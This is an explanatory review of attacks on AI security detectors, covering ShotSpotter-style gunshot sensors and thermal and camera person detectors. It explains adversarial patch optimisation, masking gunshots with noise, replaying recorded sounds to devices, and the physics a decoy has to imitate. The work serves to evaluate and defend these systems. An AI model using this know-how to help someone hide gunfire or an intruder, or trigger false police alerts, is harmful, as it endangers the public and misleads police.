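# Spoofing the sensors of security AI: attacks on acoustic, thermal and camera detectors, and whether varied training data helps

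## How security detectors decide, and what it means to fool one

Security systems increasingly use trained models to interpret sensor data. These programs have learned from labelled recordings or images to tell gunshots from fireworks, or people from background. A model and its sensor, which may be a microphone, thermal camera or ordinary camera, form a *detector*, which decides whether an event or object of interest is present. Police use acoustic detectors to find gunfire that nobody reports, and guards use camera detectors to find an intruder at night or a weapon in a corridor.

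Spoofing a detector means arranging the sound, heat or light that reaches the sensor so that the model gets the answer wrong. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real target. A *false-alarm attack* makes it report something that is not there, often using a *decoy*, an object or sound made to resemble a real target to the sensor.

The study of these attacks grew out of work on software. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists spam filters among the early targets, in 2004. It reports that two groups independently found an effective general method for misleading neural networks in 2013. Physical attacks followed, including printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier.

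### From event to alert

Gunshot detection shows the whole chain most clearly, because SoundThinking describes its ShotSpotter system to investors in some detail. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a network of 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each sensor filters out traffic and wind and reacts only to impulses, which are short, sudden sounds. It measures an impulse's sharpness, strength, duration, and rise and decay times, then sends these measurements to the company's servers with the time and angle of arrival. The servers check whether at least three sensors picked up the same impulse and calculate where it came from. A classifier, which is the trained model in the chain, then assesses whether the sound resembles gunfire. Sounds that pass go to human reviewers, who listen to a short clip. The clip runs from two seconds before the event to four seconds after it, according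 to ICJIA's *Police Technology*, a guide from an Illinois state agency. If the reviewers confirm gunfire, police receive an alert about 45 seconds after the shot.

Many sound classifiers work on spectrograms, which are pictures of frequency over time. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, studied five models, four of which took spectrograms as input. For three of them, the software sampled the sound 32,000 times a second, cut it into overlapping windows of about 32 milliseconds, and measured the energy in each of 64 frequency bands. Set side by side, the windows form an image with about sixty columns for every second of sound. A gunshot shows up as a bright vertical stripe across most frequencies with a fading tail of echoes, and many other bangs look much the same.

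ShotSpotter's patent *Systems and methods involving creation and/or utilization of image mosaic in classification* describes a way to tell similar bangs apart. Bangs carry little information compared with speech or music, and the recorded waveform depends more on the trees and buildings along the way than on the source. The patent's method combines several pictures into one mosaic and classifies it with a network built for sorting images. The mosaic can include the waveform, a breakdown by frequency, a diagram of the sensors that reported the sound and a graph of recent incidents nearby, so the resulting score depends on more than the sound itself.

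A thermal camera measures heat radiation and turns it into a grid of brightness values. On a cool night, a person stands out as a warm upright shape with little surface detail. The model then processes the image as it would an ordinary video frame, finding objects as well as naming them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the detector YOLOv2, which covers the frame with candidate positions and gives each one a probability that it contains an object. Software discards the weak candidates, merges those that overlap, and leaves a box with a label such as "person". A model trained to find guns works the same way, though a gun fills far fewer pixels than the person holding it. Because one surviving box is enough to reveal someone, Bagley and colleagues designed their patterns to lower the highest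 of all the candidate probabilities.

Surveillance software seldom relies on a single frame. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes systems that follow each person from frame to frame, match identities and sometimes combine visible and thermal images before they start a recording or raise an alert. A person whom the detector misses in one frame but finds in the next may therefore stay in the system's records throughout.

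A false-alarm attack on ShotSpotter has to fool the classifier and then a trained listener, while a hiding attack has to fool only the classifier, because SoundThinking says nobody reviews sounds that the software rates as obviously not gunfire. It is unclear how strictly the company applied that rule in the past. Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* describes a 2020 Chicago murder case in which the algorithm labelled a noise a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer still listened to it and relabelled it a gunshot. The company said in 2021 that its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time.

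### One threshold, two kinds of mistake

The model's output is a score, usually between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the value above which a score counts as a detection. That value is the threshold. Suppose a gunshot detector receives 1,000 loud sounds in a month, of which 100 are gunshots and 900 are fireworks, backfires and building work. (The figures are made up, to show the arithmetic.)

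| Threshold | Gunshots caught, of 100 | Harmless sounds reported, of 900 | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 180 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 27 more gunshots but adds 171 false reports. An attacker who alters a gunshot so that its score drops from 0.85 to 0.6 hides it from a detector set at 0.8, but a detector set at 0.5 still catches it. If the attacker instead alters a firework so that its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it triggers the detector set at 0.5 but not the one set at 0.8. Lowering the threshold therefore makes hiding attacks harder and false-alarm attacks easier, and raising it does the opposite. A defence is worthwhile only if it moves the scores of real and harmless events further apart, so a study that measures a defence against hiding without counting the false alarms it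 adds is incomplete.

Published error rates also need some care because "false positive rate" has two meanings. ShotSpotter's patent defines it as the share of dispatched alerts that are of no concern to police, which is the last column of the table. Many researchers use it for the share of harmless sounds that set off an alert, which is 1%, 5% or 20% in the example. The two rates can differ by a factor of ten for the same detector in the same month.

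A score of 0.98 does not mean the model has a 98% chance of being right. The patent notes that machine-learning systems' scores tend to overstate their accuracy. It describes a correction that groups past incidents by score, counts how many in each group the model got right, and uses those results to interpret new scores. This works only as long as new sounds resemble the old ones, and an attacker can try to produce sounds that don't.

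### Errors, disturbances and adversarial examples

Detectors also make ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. Fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can all trigger false gunshot reports, as ICJIA notes, and EFF's *Gunshot Detection*, an overview by a digital-rights group, cites reports that such systems missed real gunshots. A crude disturbance, such as loud noise or a covered lens, is deliberate but does not exploit how the model works. An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In its optimised form, a computer searches for the change that moves the model's score the most. When the attacker confines that change to a pattern placed on an object or a person, the result is an *adversarial patch*.

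Subramanian and colleagues compared crude and optimised attacks by trying to make the five models mislabel 246 recordings from 41 classes of sound. White noise at a hundredth of the original sound's power succeeded 21% of the time. Optimised changes succeeded 99.5% of the time at roughly one forty-thousandth of the original's power, which left the altered recordings almost indistinguishable from the originals. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers edited sound files directly, knew everything about each model, and counted any wrong label as a success. A criminal would need the model to label a gunshot as something harmless.

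Crude methods also deserve attention. NIST cites a case study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Phishing is cheap to attempt and easy to repeat, so the comparison with a gunshot or a break-in is loose, but the study is rare evidence of what attackers do outside research.

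### What an attacker knows and controls

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows how the target model works internally. This assumption favors the attacker, and NIST studies it to test systems against the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can sometimes send the model inputs and see its outputs. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. That is feasible against an online service but much less so against a city's microphones, because the attacker would have to make up to a thousand suspicious bangs and watch whether police responded.

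The more plausible route is *transfer*, in which an attack designed on one model also works on another. Bagley and colleagues assume an attacker who designs a patch with full knowledge of one person detector and expects it to work on detectors the attacker has never seen. Transfer can be weak. When Subramanian and colleagues tried the sounds that fooled one of their models on the other four, the highest success rate for any pairing was 10%, and most were far lower, even though all five models were trained on the same dataset.

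An attacker may also know what protection is in place and design around it, which is called an *adaptive attack*. NIST insists on testing defences against such attacks because the field has a history of defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Two of these defences change what a model learns from. *Data augmentation* adds variety to the training data by altering recordings or images, for example with noise or changed lighting. *Adversarial training* targets the model's own weak points by attacking it as it learns and training it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. NIST considers adversarial training among the most promising defences, but says it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

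Attackers also differ in how much of the input they control, which is separate from how much they know about the model. An attacker who can edit the file that enters the model can set every pixel or sample, but one standing in front of a camera controls only something like a shirt or a placard, with little control over the distance, angle, light or make of camera. Patch designers try to compensate by optimising over many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, which amounts to data augmentation for the attacker.

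### Measuring an attack, on file and in the world

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim. Each study defines its own aim and what counts as a trial. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patterns in front of a camera, and the rate for each combination of distance and angle comes from 20 trials. With so few trials, a result of 18 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99%. The patterns worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, closer than most surveillance cameras get to people. A raw rate can also include detection failures that would have happened without the attack, because of poor light or an awkward angle. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) therefore subtracts the failure rate without the patch and calls the remainder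 "attack gain".

*Average precision* (AP) measures, from 0 to 100%, how well a detector finds objects without false detections across all thresholds, so a successful attack lowers it. In a physical test of 540 phone-camera frames in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), AP under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, because the patch lost its effect. Because AP averages over thresholds, it doesn't show how many people the system will miss at the one threshold an operator uses. A drop in AP can also come from either missed people or false detections.

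Many studies calculate these numbers by pasting a pattern into existing images. A *physical test*, in which a real sensor captures the attack, is stronger evidence. Yuan and Zhang compared physical and digital tests. They fixed printed patches to road signs, a laptop, a book and similar objects in seven real scenes, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They also warped a digital copy of each patch to fit the camera's viewpoint and laid it over a computer-rendered image of the same scene. Overall, the success rate was 45% for the printed patches and 52% for the overlays. Within a metre and at angles above 45 degrees, however, it was 0.2% for the printed patches and 60% for the overlays. The warped copy kept a front-facing appearance that a flat piece of paper loses when viewed from the side.

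The overlay could also underestimate the attack. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, it predicted 14% where the printed patches achieved 25%. Digital results can therefore err in either direction, so a reader cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. The experiment tested an image classifier, and the gap may well differ for a person detector or a microphone.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

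Physics can establish what a loudspeaker or a warm object would have to emit to match the real thing at the sensor, and these limits hold for any model. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model would accept a poor imitation. Researchers can run thousands of digital experiments, which are good for exposing a weakness in a model and for comparing attacks under equal conditions. Physical tests show that an attack can still work after passing through air and a lens, though usually only for the few people, places and devices that the researchers chose.

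Benchmarks test many defences against the same attacks, which makes the scores comparable but also lets designers tune their defences to those attacks. Most laboratory studies, including physical tests, examine a single model or sensor in isolation. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that an attack's success rate on individual frames is little guide to how it would fare against a surveillance system that retains information from earlier frames, compares sensors and alerts a person.

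Audits and incident records cover the complete system, including the police response. They are most informative about false alerts, because an officer who finds nothing at the scene can record that. However, finding nothing does not prove that nobody fired, and there is rarely proof of whether someone caused a false alert on purpose. The records contain almost nothing about hiding attacks, because a successful one produces no alert to audit, and a missed gunshot is recorded only if someone else reports it.

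## What a false signal has to reproduce: the physics of sound, heat and light

A microphone several hundred metres from a gun receives a weakened, echoing version of the shot, and a camera records only the light or heat that reaches its lens. An attacker therefore only has to imitate the signal at the sensor, which can be much easier than imitating the source. How much easier depends on whether the signal is sound, heat or light.

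### The sound of a gunshot

Most of a gun's noise comes from hot gas bursting out of the muzzle behind the bullet. This *muzzle blast* lasts only a few milliseconds and can peak above 150 dB near the gun (Maher and Shaw, *Deciphering Gunshot Recordings*). Maher (2025) gives peaks of about 170 dB, or 6,000 pascals, in *Measured directionality of firearm muzzle blast sounds for audio forensic analysis*. That pressure is roughly 6% of normal air pressure and 300 times the sound pressure at 120 dB, a typical level right in front of a concert loudspeaker.

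The blast is much louder in some directions than in others. Maher placed twelve microphones in a half-circle three metres from the muzzle, and raised the whole arrangement three metres so that each blast ended before its echo returned from the ground. All ten types of firearm and ammunition were louder in front than behind. The difference was 20 dB, or ten times the sound pressure, for two rifles, 15 dB for three pistols and 6 dB for one of the revolver tests. The variation over all directions could exceed 20 dB. Turning a gun around often changed its sound more than swapping it for another gun. Revolvers produced a double bang to the side and rear, because gas escapes at both ends of the barrel.

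Successive shots from one gun also differ. Maher and Routh (2016), in *Wideband audio recordings of gunshots*, recorded ten rifle shots whose peak pressures stayed within about 10% of their average. A handgun varied more, and one of its shots lacked the sharp initial spike that nearly all the others had. The researchers could not determine why. A detector must accept all this variety to catch real gunfire, so it cannot reject a decoy just because it differs slightly from a standard gunshot. Maher warns developers that their training data must include realistic variation with direction, which sound-effects recordings lack.

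A bullet that travels faster than sound also produces a shock wave, which spreads out behind it in a cone. The angle between the bullet's path and the side of the cone is arcsin(1/M), where M is the bullet's speed divided by the speed of sound. Maher and Shaw fired a rifle bullet at 831.5 metres per second in cold air, where sound travelled at 328 metres per second, so M was about 2.5 and the angle about 23 degrees. At those speeds, a microphone 9 metres ahead of the muzzle and 8 metres to the side would receive the shock wave about 3.5 milliseconds before the muzzle blast. A microphone behind the gun would receive no shock wave, and a bullet slower than sound does not produce one. A detector can therefore treat a shock wave as evidence of gunfire, but it would miss some gunshots if it required one.

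The surroundings change the signal further. Maher, in *Acoustical Characterization of Gunshots*, estimates that wind and temperature differences can shift the sound level by 20 dB or more over a few hundred metres. Buildings block the direct sound and add echoes, which can last for seconds after a blast of a few milliseconds.

### Why a loudspeaker is not a gun

A recording of a gunshot played through a loudspeaker differs from a real shot, partly because recording changes the sound. Gunshots overload ordinary microphones, which cut off the top of the peak. A low sampling rate shrinks or removes the initial spike, and a phone's audio compression distorts what is left. The recording also contains echoes from the place where it was made, and playing it in a new place adds more. Film gunshots are an extreme case because they consist mostly of reverberation, as Maher and Shaw point out.

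A loudspeaker's diaphragm has mass and can travel only a short distance, so it cannot raise the air pressure as quickly or as high as gas escaping from a barrel. The loudspeaker also stays in one place, whereas a shock wave comes from a source moving along the bullet's path. A single loudspeaker therefore cannot reproduce the different delays between shock wave and muzzle blast that microphones in different places would pick up from a real rifle shot.

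Distance removes part of this disadvantage. In open air, sound drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so a rifle is 40 dB quieter at 300 metres than at 3 metres, even before air and buildings absorb any of it. The sensors also discard detail. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes ShotSpotter sensors that reach their maximum reading at about 93 dB. The sensors measure each pulse at 48,000 samples a second, but the audio clip sent to the classifier has only 12,000 a second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 6,000 hertz. Much of the fine structure that a loudspeaker fails to reproduce would therefore also be missing from a distant recording of a real shot.

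A false sound must still be loud enough to reach at least three sensors, which may be hundreds of metres apart. The pattern of loudness across those sensors is a weaker test for a fake than it might appear, because distance alone is a poor guide to signal strength. Calhoun and colleagues found this when they compared recordings of the same three pistol shots at distances from 79 to 775 metres.

### Locating a sound from its arrival times

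Arrival times are more dependable than loudness. *Multilateration* finds a source from differences in when its sound reaches several microphones. French, Canadian and British forces used it to locate artillery in the First World War.

Suppose that four sensors pick up a bang on a day when sound travels at 340 metres per second, its speed at about 15 °C. (The layout is invented.)

| Sensor | Position relative to A | Arrival time after A | Distance from the source |
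|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 340 m |
| B | 610 m east, 540 m north | 0.5 s | 510 m |
| C | 440 m west, 620 m north | 1.0 s | 680 m |
| D | 560 m east, 450 m south | 1.5 s | 850 m |

The system has only the sensors' positions and the arrival times. These don't include the time of the bang itself, so the system uses the differences between arrival times. The sound reached B half a second after it reached A, so the source must be 170 metres farther from B than from A. The points that meet this condition form a curve called a hyperbola. Sensor C gives a second curve, on which every point is 340 metres farther from C than from A. The curves cross at a single point, 160 metres east and 300 metres north of A. Since that point is 340 metres from A, the bang happened one second before A detected it.

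Three sensors can produce a believable location even if one of the times is wrong. The fourth provides a check, because sound from the crossing point should reach D 1.5 seconds after it reaches A. If the measured delay is 1.9 seconds instead, the sound travelled an extra 136 metres, perhaps by bouncing off a building, or D picked up a different sound. With four sensors, the system can detect that the times disagree but not which one is wrong. With five or more, it can find the largest group of times that fit a single source and discard the others. This usually removes echoes, because each sensor receives a different pattern of them.

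The method works well in good conditions. In 2018, police in Pittsburgh fired 324 handgun rounds at nine places, singly and in bursts. Calhoun and colleagues report that the system detected all 162 shooting incidents and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres. They worked for ShotSpotter and held a stake in it. The test took place on a still night after the leaves had fallen, when sound carries well.

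Multilateration exposes fakes that did not come from one place at one moment. If a recording is played quietly beside one sensor, the others don't detect it. Unrelated bangs near several sensors are detected at times that don't fit any single location, unless those times happen to match a single source to within a few hundredths of a second. Arranging such a match would require knowing where the sensors are, and US courts routinely remove those locations from trial records.

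Multilateration cannot expose a firework, or a loudspeaker loud enough to reach several sensors, because each is a single source. The system would locate it correctly, but the classifier and the human reviewer would still have to identify the sound. The accurate location might make a false alert more convincing, although it would also lead police to the spot where somebody caused it. Multilateration does not protect against attacks that hide a shot, and may even help them slightly, since a shot that reaches only two sensors cannot be located from arrival times alone.

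### Heat: radiation rather than temperature

Because a thermal camera measures radiation, any temperature on its screen is only an estimate. For an opaque surface, the radiation leaving each square metre is approximately

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

The first part is the radiation that the surface emits because it is warm. T is its temperature in kelvin (Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The *emissivity*, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part is the radiation that the surface reflects from its surroundings, which are at temperature Tₛ. It contains 1 − ε because a poor emitter is a good reflector. Physicists call this a grey-body model because it assumes the same emissivity at every wavelength.

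The textbook demonstration is Leslie's cube, a metal box full of hot water with one side painted matt black and another polished. Take water at 80 °C and a room at 20 °C, with typical emissivities for the two sides:

| Side of the cube | Emissivity | Emitted, W/m² | Reflected, W/m² | Total, W/m² | Apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt black | 0.95 | 836 | 21 | 857 | 78 °C |
| Polished | 0.05 | 44 | 397 | 441 | 24 °C |

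Both sides are at 80 °C, but a camera set to treat every surface as a perfect emitter would show one as hot and the other as barely warmer than the room. Nine-tenths of the radiation from the polished side comes from the room. (A real camera would give somewhat different figures, because it records only a band of infrared wavelengths and the formula covers all of them.)

Skin and most fabrics emit heat more like the black side than the polished one, so a person's brightness in a thermal image depends mainly on the surface temperature of their skin and clothes. The detector also needs contrast with the background. If both are treated as perfect emitters, a 30 °C surface gives off 114 watts per square metre more than a background at 10 °C, but only 12.5 more than one at 28 °C. On a hot evening, the same person therefore has about one-ninth of the contrast, even without an attack. Many cameras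 also rescale the brightness of each frame, so a person can look lighter or darker depending on what else is in view.

A thermal decoy has to stand out from its background about as much as a person would and have a similar outline, but it does not have to be at body temperature. If the system tracks objects over time, the decoy may also have to move like a person.

Hiding from a thermal camera is physically harder, because a person keeps producing heat, about 100 watts at rest. A covering can delay that heat or spread it over a larger area, but the heat must eventually escape. The apparent temperature of a reflective surface depends on what it reflects, so it may blend in when facing one way and stand out when facing another.

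Patterns designed for ordinary cameras mostly disappear in a thermal image. A sheet of paper settles at nearly the same temperature all over, and common inks tend to have similar emissivities, so the thermal camera records a plain rectangle. A pattern shows up in a thermal image only if its parts differ in temperature or emissivity.

### Light: what happens to a printed pattern

An ordinary camera records reflected light, which an attacker can control much more finely because a printer can lay down thousands of coloured dots. However, the printer limits which colours the attacker can use. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the ones they had asked for. When they restricted their patterns to colours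 the printer could produce, the simulated attacks became stronger against some models and weaker against others.

Distance removes fine detail. An object's width in the image, in pixels, is fL/d, where L is its real width, d is its distance from the camera and f is the lens's focal length expressed in pixels. With an f of 1,000, a pattern 40 centimetres wide spans 80 pixels at 5 metres but only 20 at 20 metres, where it fills a sixteenth of the image area. Each camera pixel averages the colours of everything it covers. Shrestha and colleagues designed patterns for vehicle roofs, with 256 small squares along each two-metre side. At the camera height they assumed, one pixel covered about seven squares in each direction, so about fifty squares merged into a single colour.

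A pattern looks narrower when the camera sees it at an angle. A flat sheet turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and at 70 degrees about a third as wide. Lighting changes the colours, because the pattern can only reflect the light that falls on it. Shade darkens it, glossy paper adds glare, and the camera then adjusts the exposure and colour balance of the whole picture. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how stable an attack was.

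These losses add up, and *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on AI models that control robots, reports that patterns designed purely on a computer generally stop working once printed. Its researchers photographed a printed colour chart to predict how colours would change and allow for this in their design. More often, designers include such losses in the search for the pattern.

### The optimisation behind an adversarial patch

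Most patch designs for hiding attacks use some version of the following objective, which *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives in a general form:

minimise over p: E[S(A(x, p, t))] + λ·TV(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a photograph from a collection, for example of people in streets, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. A transforms the pattern and places it in the photograph. S is the score the detector gives the person in the resulting image, and E averages that score over many photographs and transformations. TV (total variation) measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to a low score.

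Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied this approach to people. Their software placed a pattern of random colours on photographs of pedestrians, calculated how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the total, and adjusted the pattern to lower that total. It repeated these steps with new examples, leaving the detector unchanged. The attack is white-box because it calculates these effects directly. For S, Thys and colleagues used the highest of the detector's candidate probabilities, as Bagley and colleagues later did. They also tried lowering the score for "person", but the detector then tended to relabel the person as something else. One of their patterns came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

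The smoothness penalty makes sense because distance blurs fine detail. A row of eight pixels that alternate between black and white contains seven abrupt changes, while four black pixels followed by four white ones contain only one. If the camera is far enough away to merge each neighbouring pair, the alternating row turns uniform grey, but the two blocks stay black and white. The penalty steers the search towards patterns like the two blocks. Bagley and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to attacks on digital images, which fits the idea that it mainly helps physical attacks. They went further and had the software group pixels into larger patches of a single colour as the design progressed.

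Thys and colleagues added a third term, a *non-printability score*, which is the distance between each colour in the pattern and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers usually take this list from a generic set of colours instead of measuring the printer they will use.

The averaging comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named it *expectation over transformation*. Earlier methods optimised an image for a single view, and small changes in angle or lighting often undid the effect. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a detector reports a person when the score is 0.5 or higher, and compare two patterns under three conditions:

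| Pattern | Facing the camera | Turned slightly | In shade | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for one view | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Optimised for the average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A search that considers only the first condition picks the first pattern, which hides the person only there. A search for the lowest average picks the second, which works much less well facing the camera but hides the person in all three conditions. The average is still an imperfect goal for an attacker because it can be low even if a few views have high scores, and one such view may be enough for the system to report the person.

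The same method can also cause false alarms if the search raises a score instead of lowering it. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. They treated the printer's colour errors as one more random transformation, so the design worked without an exact model of the printer.

The attacker has to choose the range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally required larger changes to an object's appearance, and that no solution exists if the range is too wide. They also give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Thys and colleagues, for instance, rotated their pattern by up to 20 degrees within the plane of the image, as if the wearer had tilted it, but did not simulate turning it away from the camera. Yuan and Zhang add that averaging improves a patch's design but does not establish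 how well it will work in a real scene, where the pattern is fixed and the camera's position and the target's movement determine which views occur. A pattern designed for a camera at chest height may therefore fail against one mounted high in the corner of a room.

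## Experiments on sound detectors: masked gunshots, replayed sounds and altered audio

The simplest way to attack a sound detector is to play noise over the sound it is supposed to catch. *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (dos Santos and Nilizadeh, 2021) is an early practical study of this attack on audio event detection (AED). The researchers considered a home burglar who knows nothing about the detector's internals but can bring a loudspeaker. They argue that the noise doesn't have to be hidden, because anyone nearby would take it for traffic or music.

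### Masking a gunshot with noise

The researchers trained separate classifiers for several sounds, including gunshots and breaking glass. They trained each one on spectrograms of 1,000 clips of its target sound and 1,000 harmless clips, then tested it on 150 new clips of each kind. On clean audio, the gunshot and glass classifiers were each 99% accurate. This was an easy test, because the harmless clips contained pumps, fans, valves, music and children playing, but no fireworks or backfiring cars, the sounds that gunshot detectors in use confuse with gunfire.

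Next, the researchers digitally mixed noise into the target clips and left the harmless clips unchanged. They used background noise (traffic and conversation) and white noise, which is equally strong at every frequency. The white noise levels below are fractions of the loudest point in each clip.

| Added noise | Gunshot accuracy | Gunshots missed | Glass accuracy | Glass breaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
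| None | 99% | 2% at most | 99% | 2% at most |
| Background | 92% | 16% | 71% | 58% |
| White, level 0.005 | 66% | 68% | 98% | 4% |
| White, level 0.05 | 59% | 82% | 93% | 14% |
| White, level 0.5 | 50% | nearly all | 61% | 78% |

The shares of missed sounds follow from the published accuracies. Half of the test clips were harmless and free of noise, so a classifier that missed every gunshot would still score 50%. In their abstract, dos Santos and Nilizadeh report that the attack was "nearly 100%" successful with white noise at level 0.05. However, an accuracy of 59% implies that the classifier missed about 82% of gunshots, which fits the reported precision. It missed practically every gunshot only at level 0.5. Background noise lowered the gunshot classifier's accuracy by just seven points, but by the same arithmetic it made the classifier miss about one gunshot in six.

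White noise hurt the gunshot classifier much more than the glass classifier, probably because of how the researchers scaled it. A gunshot's energy is concentrated in a few milliseconds, so noise at 5% of its peak can still drown out the rest of the clip, including the fading echoes. The harmless clips may also have contributed, because three of their five categories were machines that make a steady noise, and adding white noise to a gunshot clip makes it sound more like a fan.

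Much fainter noise, at level 0.0005, still cut the gunshot classifier's accuracy to 85%, which means it missed about 30% of the shots. If a shot peaks at 100 dB at the microphone, that level corresponds to noise of about 34 dB, which is quieter than most city streets at night. A classifier this sensitive to noise would fail in ordinary use even without an attacker. The experiment therefore partly measured the effect of training only on clean recordings. Retraining on noisy clips restored nearly all the accuracy in the same digital tests.

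The attack would be harder to carry out in the open air than one would expect from the table. White noise at level 0.05 is 26 dB below the peak of the shot. Near a gun, where the peak can exceed 150 dB, the noise would have to reach about 124 dB at the microphone, which is louder than a typical concert loudspeaker at close range. Farther away, the shot is weaker and the attacker needs less noise, but would have to cover many places if the network has many microphones.

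### Breaking glass in front of Google Nest devices

dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tested products that people had in their homes. They set up two Google Nest Minis and a Nest Hub, which are smart speakers that could listen for breaking glass, and smashed 48 bottles, cups and plates one or two metres away. Loudspeakers played noise during some of the breakages, raising the sound level in the room from 60 dB to 70 dB with background noise and 75 dB with white noise. In a separate test with no noise, the researchers played digital recordings of breaking glass through the loudspeakers.

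| Test | Detected | Range of true rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded glass, played back | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Real glass, no added noise | 6 of 18 | 13–59% |
| Real glass, background noise | 2 of 18 | 1–35% |
| Real glass, white noise | 1 of 12 | 0–38% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts. The three ranges for real glass overlap heavily. If background noise had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 18 and 2 of 18 would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. For white noise the figure is about 19%. Pooling the two noisy conditions gives 3 detections in 30, and the chance of a gap that large falls to about 6%, which suggests that noise may have an effect. A test would need at least 50 breakages per condition to have a good chance of distinguishing a 33% detection rate from an 11% one.

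The noise probably reduced detection, but the experiment can't show by how much. More strikingly, the devices missed two-thirds of real breakages when no attack was under way. The breakages were not unusually hard to recognise, since the researchers' own glass classifier correctly identified all 75 recordings of real breakages made by phones beside the Nest devices.

The failed playback is the best-supported difference in the table. If the devices responded equally to recorded and real glass, a gap as large as 0 of 15 against 6 of 18 would arise only about 2% of the time. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh conclude that the devices are well calibrated to detect only real sounds, but there are other possible explanations. Google may have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so that a slightly poor imitation would fail even if the model had no special protection against loudspeakers. The recordings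 may have been unsuitable, or the small portable loudspeakers may have distorted them.

Playback also leaves traces that a model could detect, whether or not its designers intended it to. For example, a replayed sound picks up a second layer of echoes, which *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) describes as measurable in recorded voices. Nobody has shown that these echoes stopped the Nest devices from reacting.

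Fifteen failures are also weak evidence that playback never works. If it succeeded 5% of the time, fifteen failures in a row would still happen in 46% of such experiments, and an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The researchers did not try to improve the recordings after the first failures, as a determined attacker would.

### Replayed and synthetic gunshots

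No published study appears to have played recorded or synthetic gunshots at a commercial gunshot detector to see whether it would raise an alert. The Pittsburgh trial of ShotSpotter that Calhoun and colleagues describe used live fire, so its results don't show how the system responds to recordings. This is a large gap, because playing a recording is the first false-alarm attack most people would think of.

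The closest experiment to such a test had a different purpose. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a low-cost detector built to catch poachers in wildlife reserves. Each station has six microphones and a small processor, which first picks out sudden sounds and then runs a gunshot classifier. If the classifier accepts a sound, the station works out its direction, and the network combines the directions into a location. The field trials used a loudspeaker instead of a shooter. The system located sounds with an average error below 6.5 metres over an area of 25,000 square metres, and below 15 metres over larger areas.

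In normal operation the system locates only sounds that its classifier has accepted, so the trials suggest that some playback can get through. They cannot show how often spoofing would succeed. Wang and colleagues report a gunshot-recognition score of 0.70, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but this measures how well the classifier separates gunshots from other sounds, not how easily a loudspeaker fools it. Loudspeakers are safer and cheaper than guns for testing a detector, but tuning a system until it reliably accepts loudspeaker playback also makes it easier to spoof.

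An older experiment, Arslan's *Impulsive Sound Detection by a Novel Energy Formula* (2017), tested decoys that make a real bang. Arslan recorded bursting balloons and "pseudo gunshots" with 25 microphones in an open field, and trained a classifier to tell them from real gunshots. The best version recognised 94.7% of the gunshots and wrongly accepted 5.6% of the other sounds. However, the real gunshots came from a sound-effects website, while the decoys were all recorded in one place, so the classifier could have scored well by learning to recognise the field and the microphones. Arslan also reports that high success rates in earlier work dropped when the noise level, location or climate changed.

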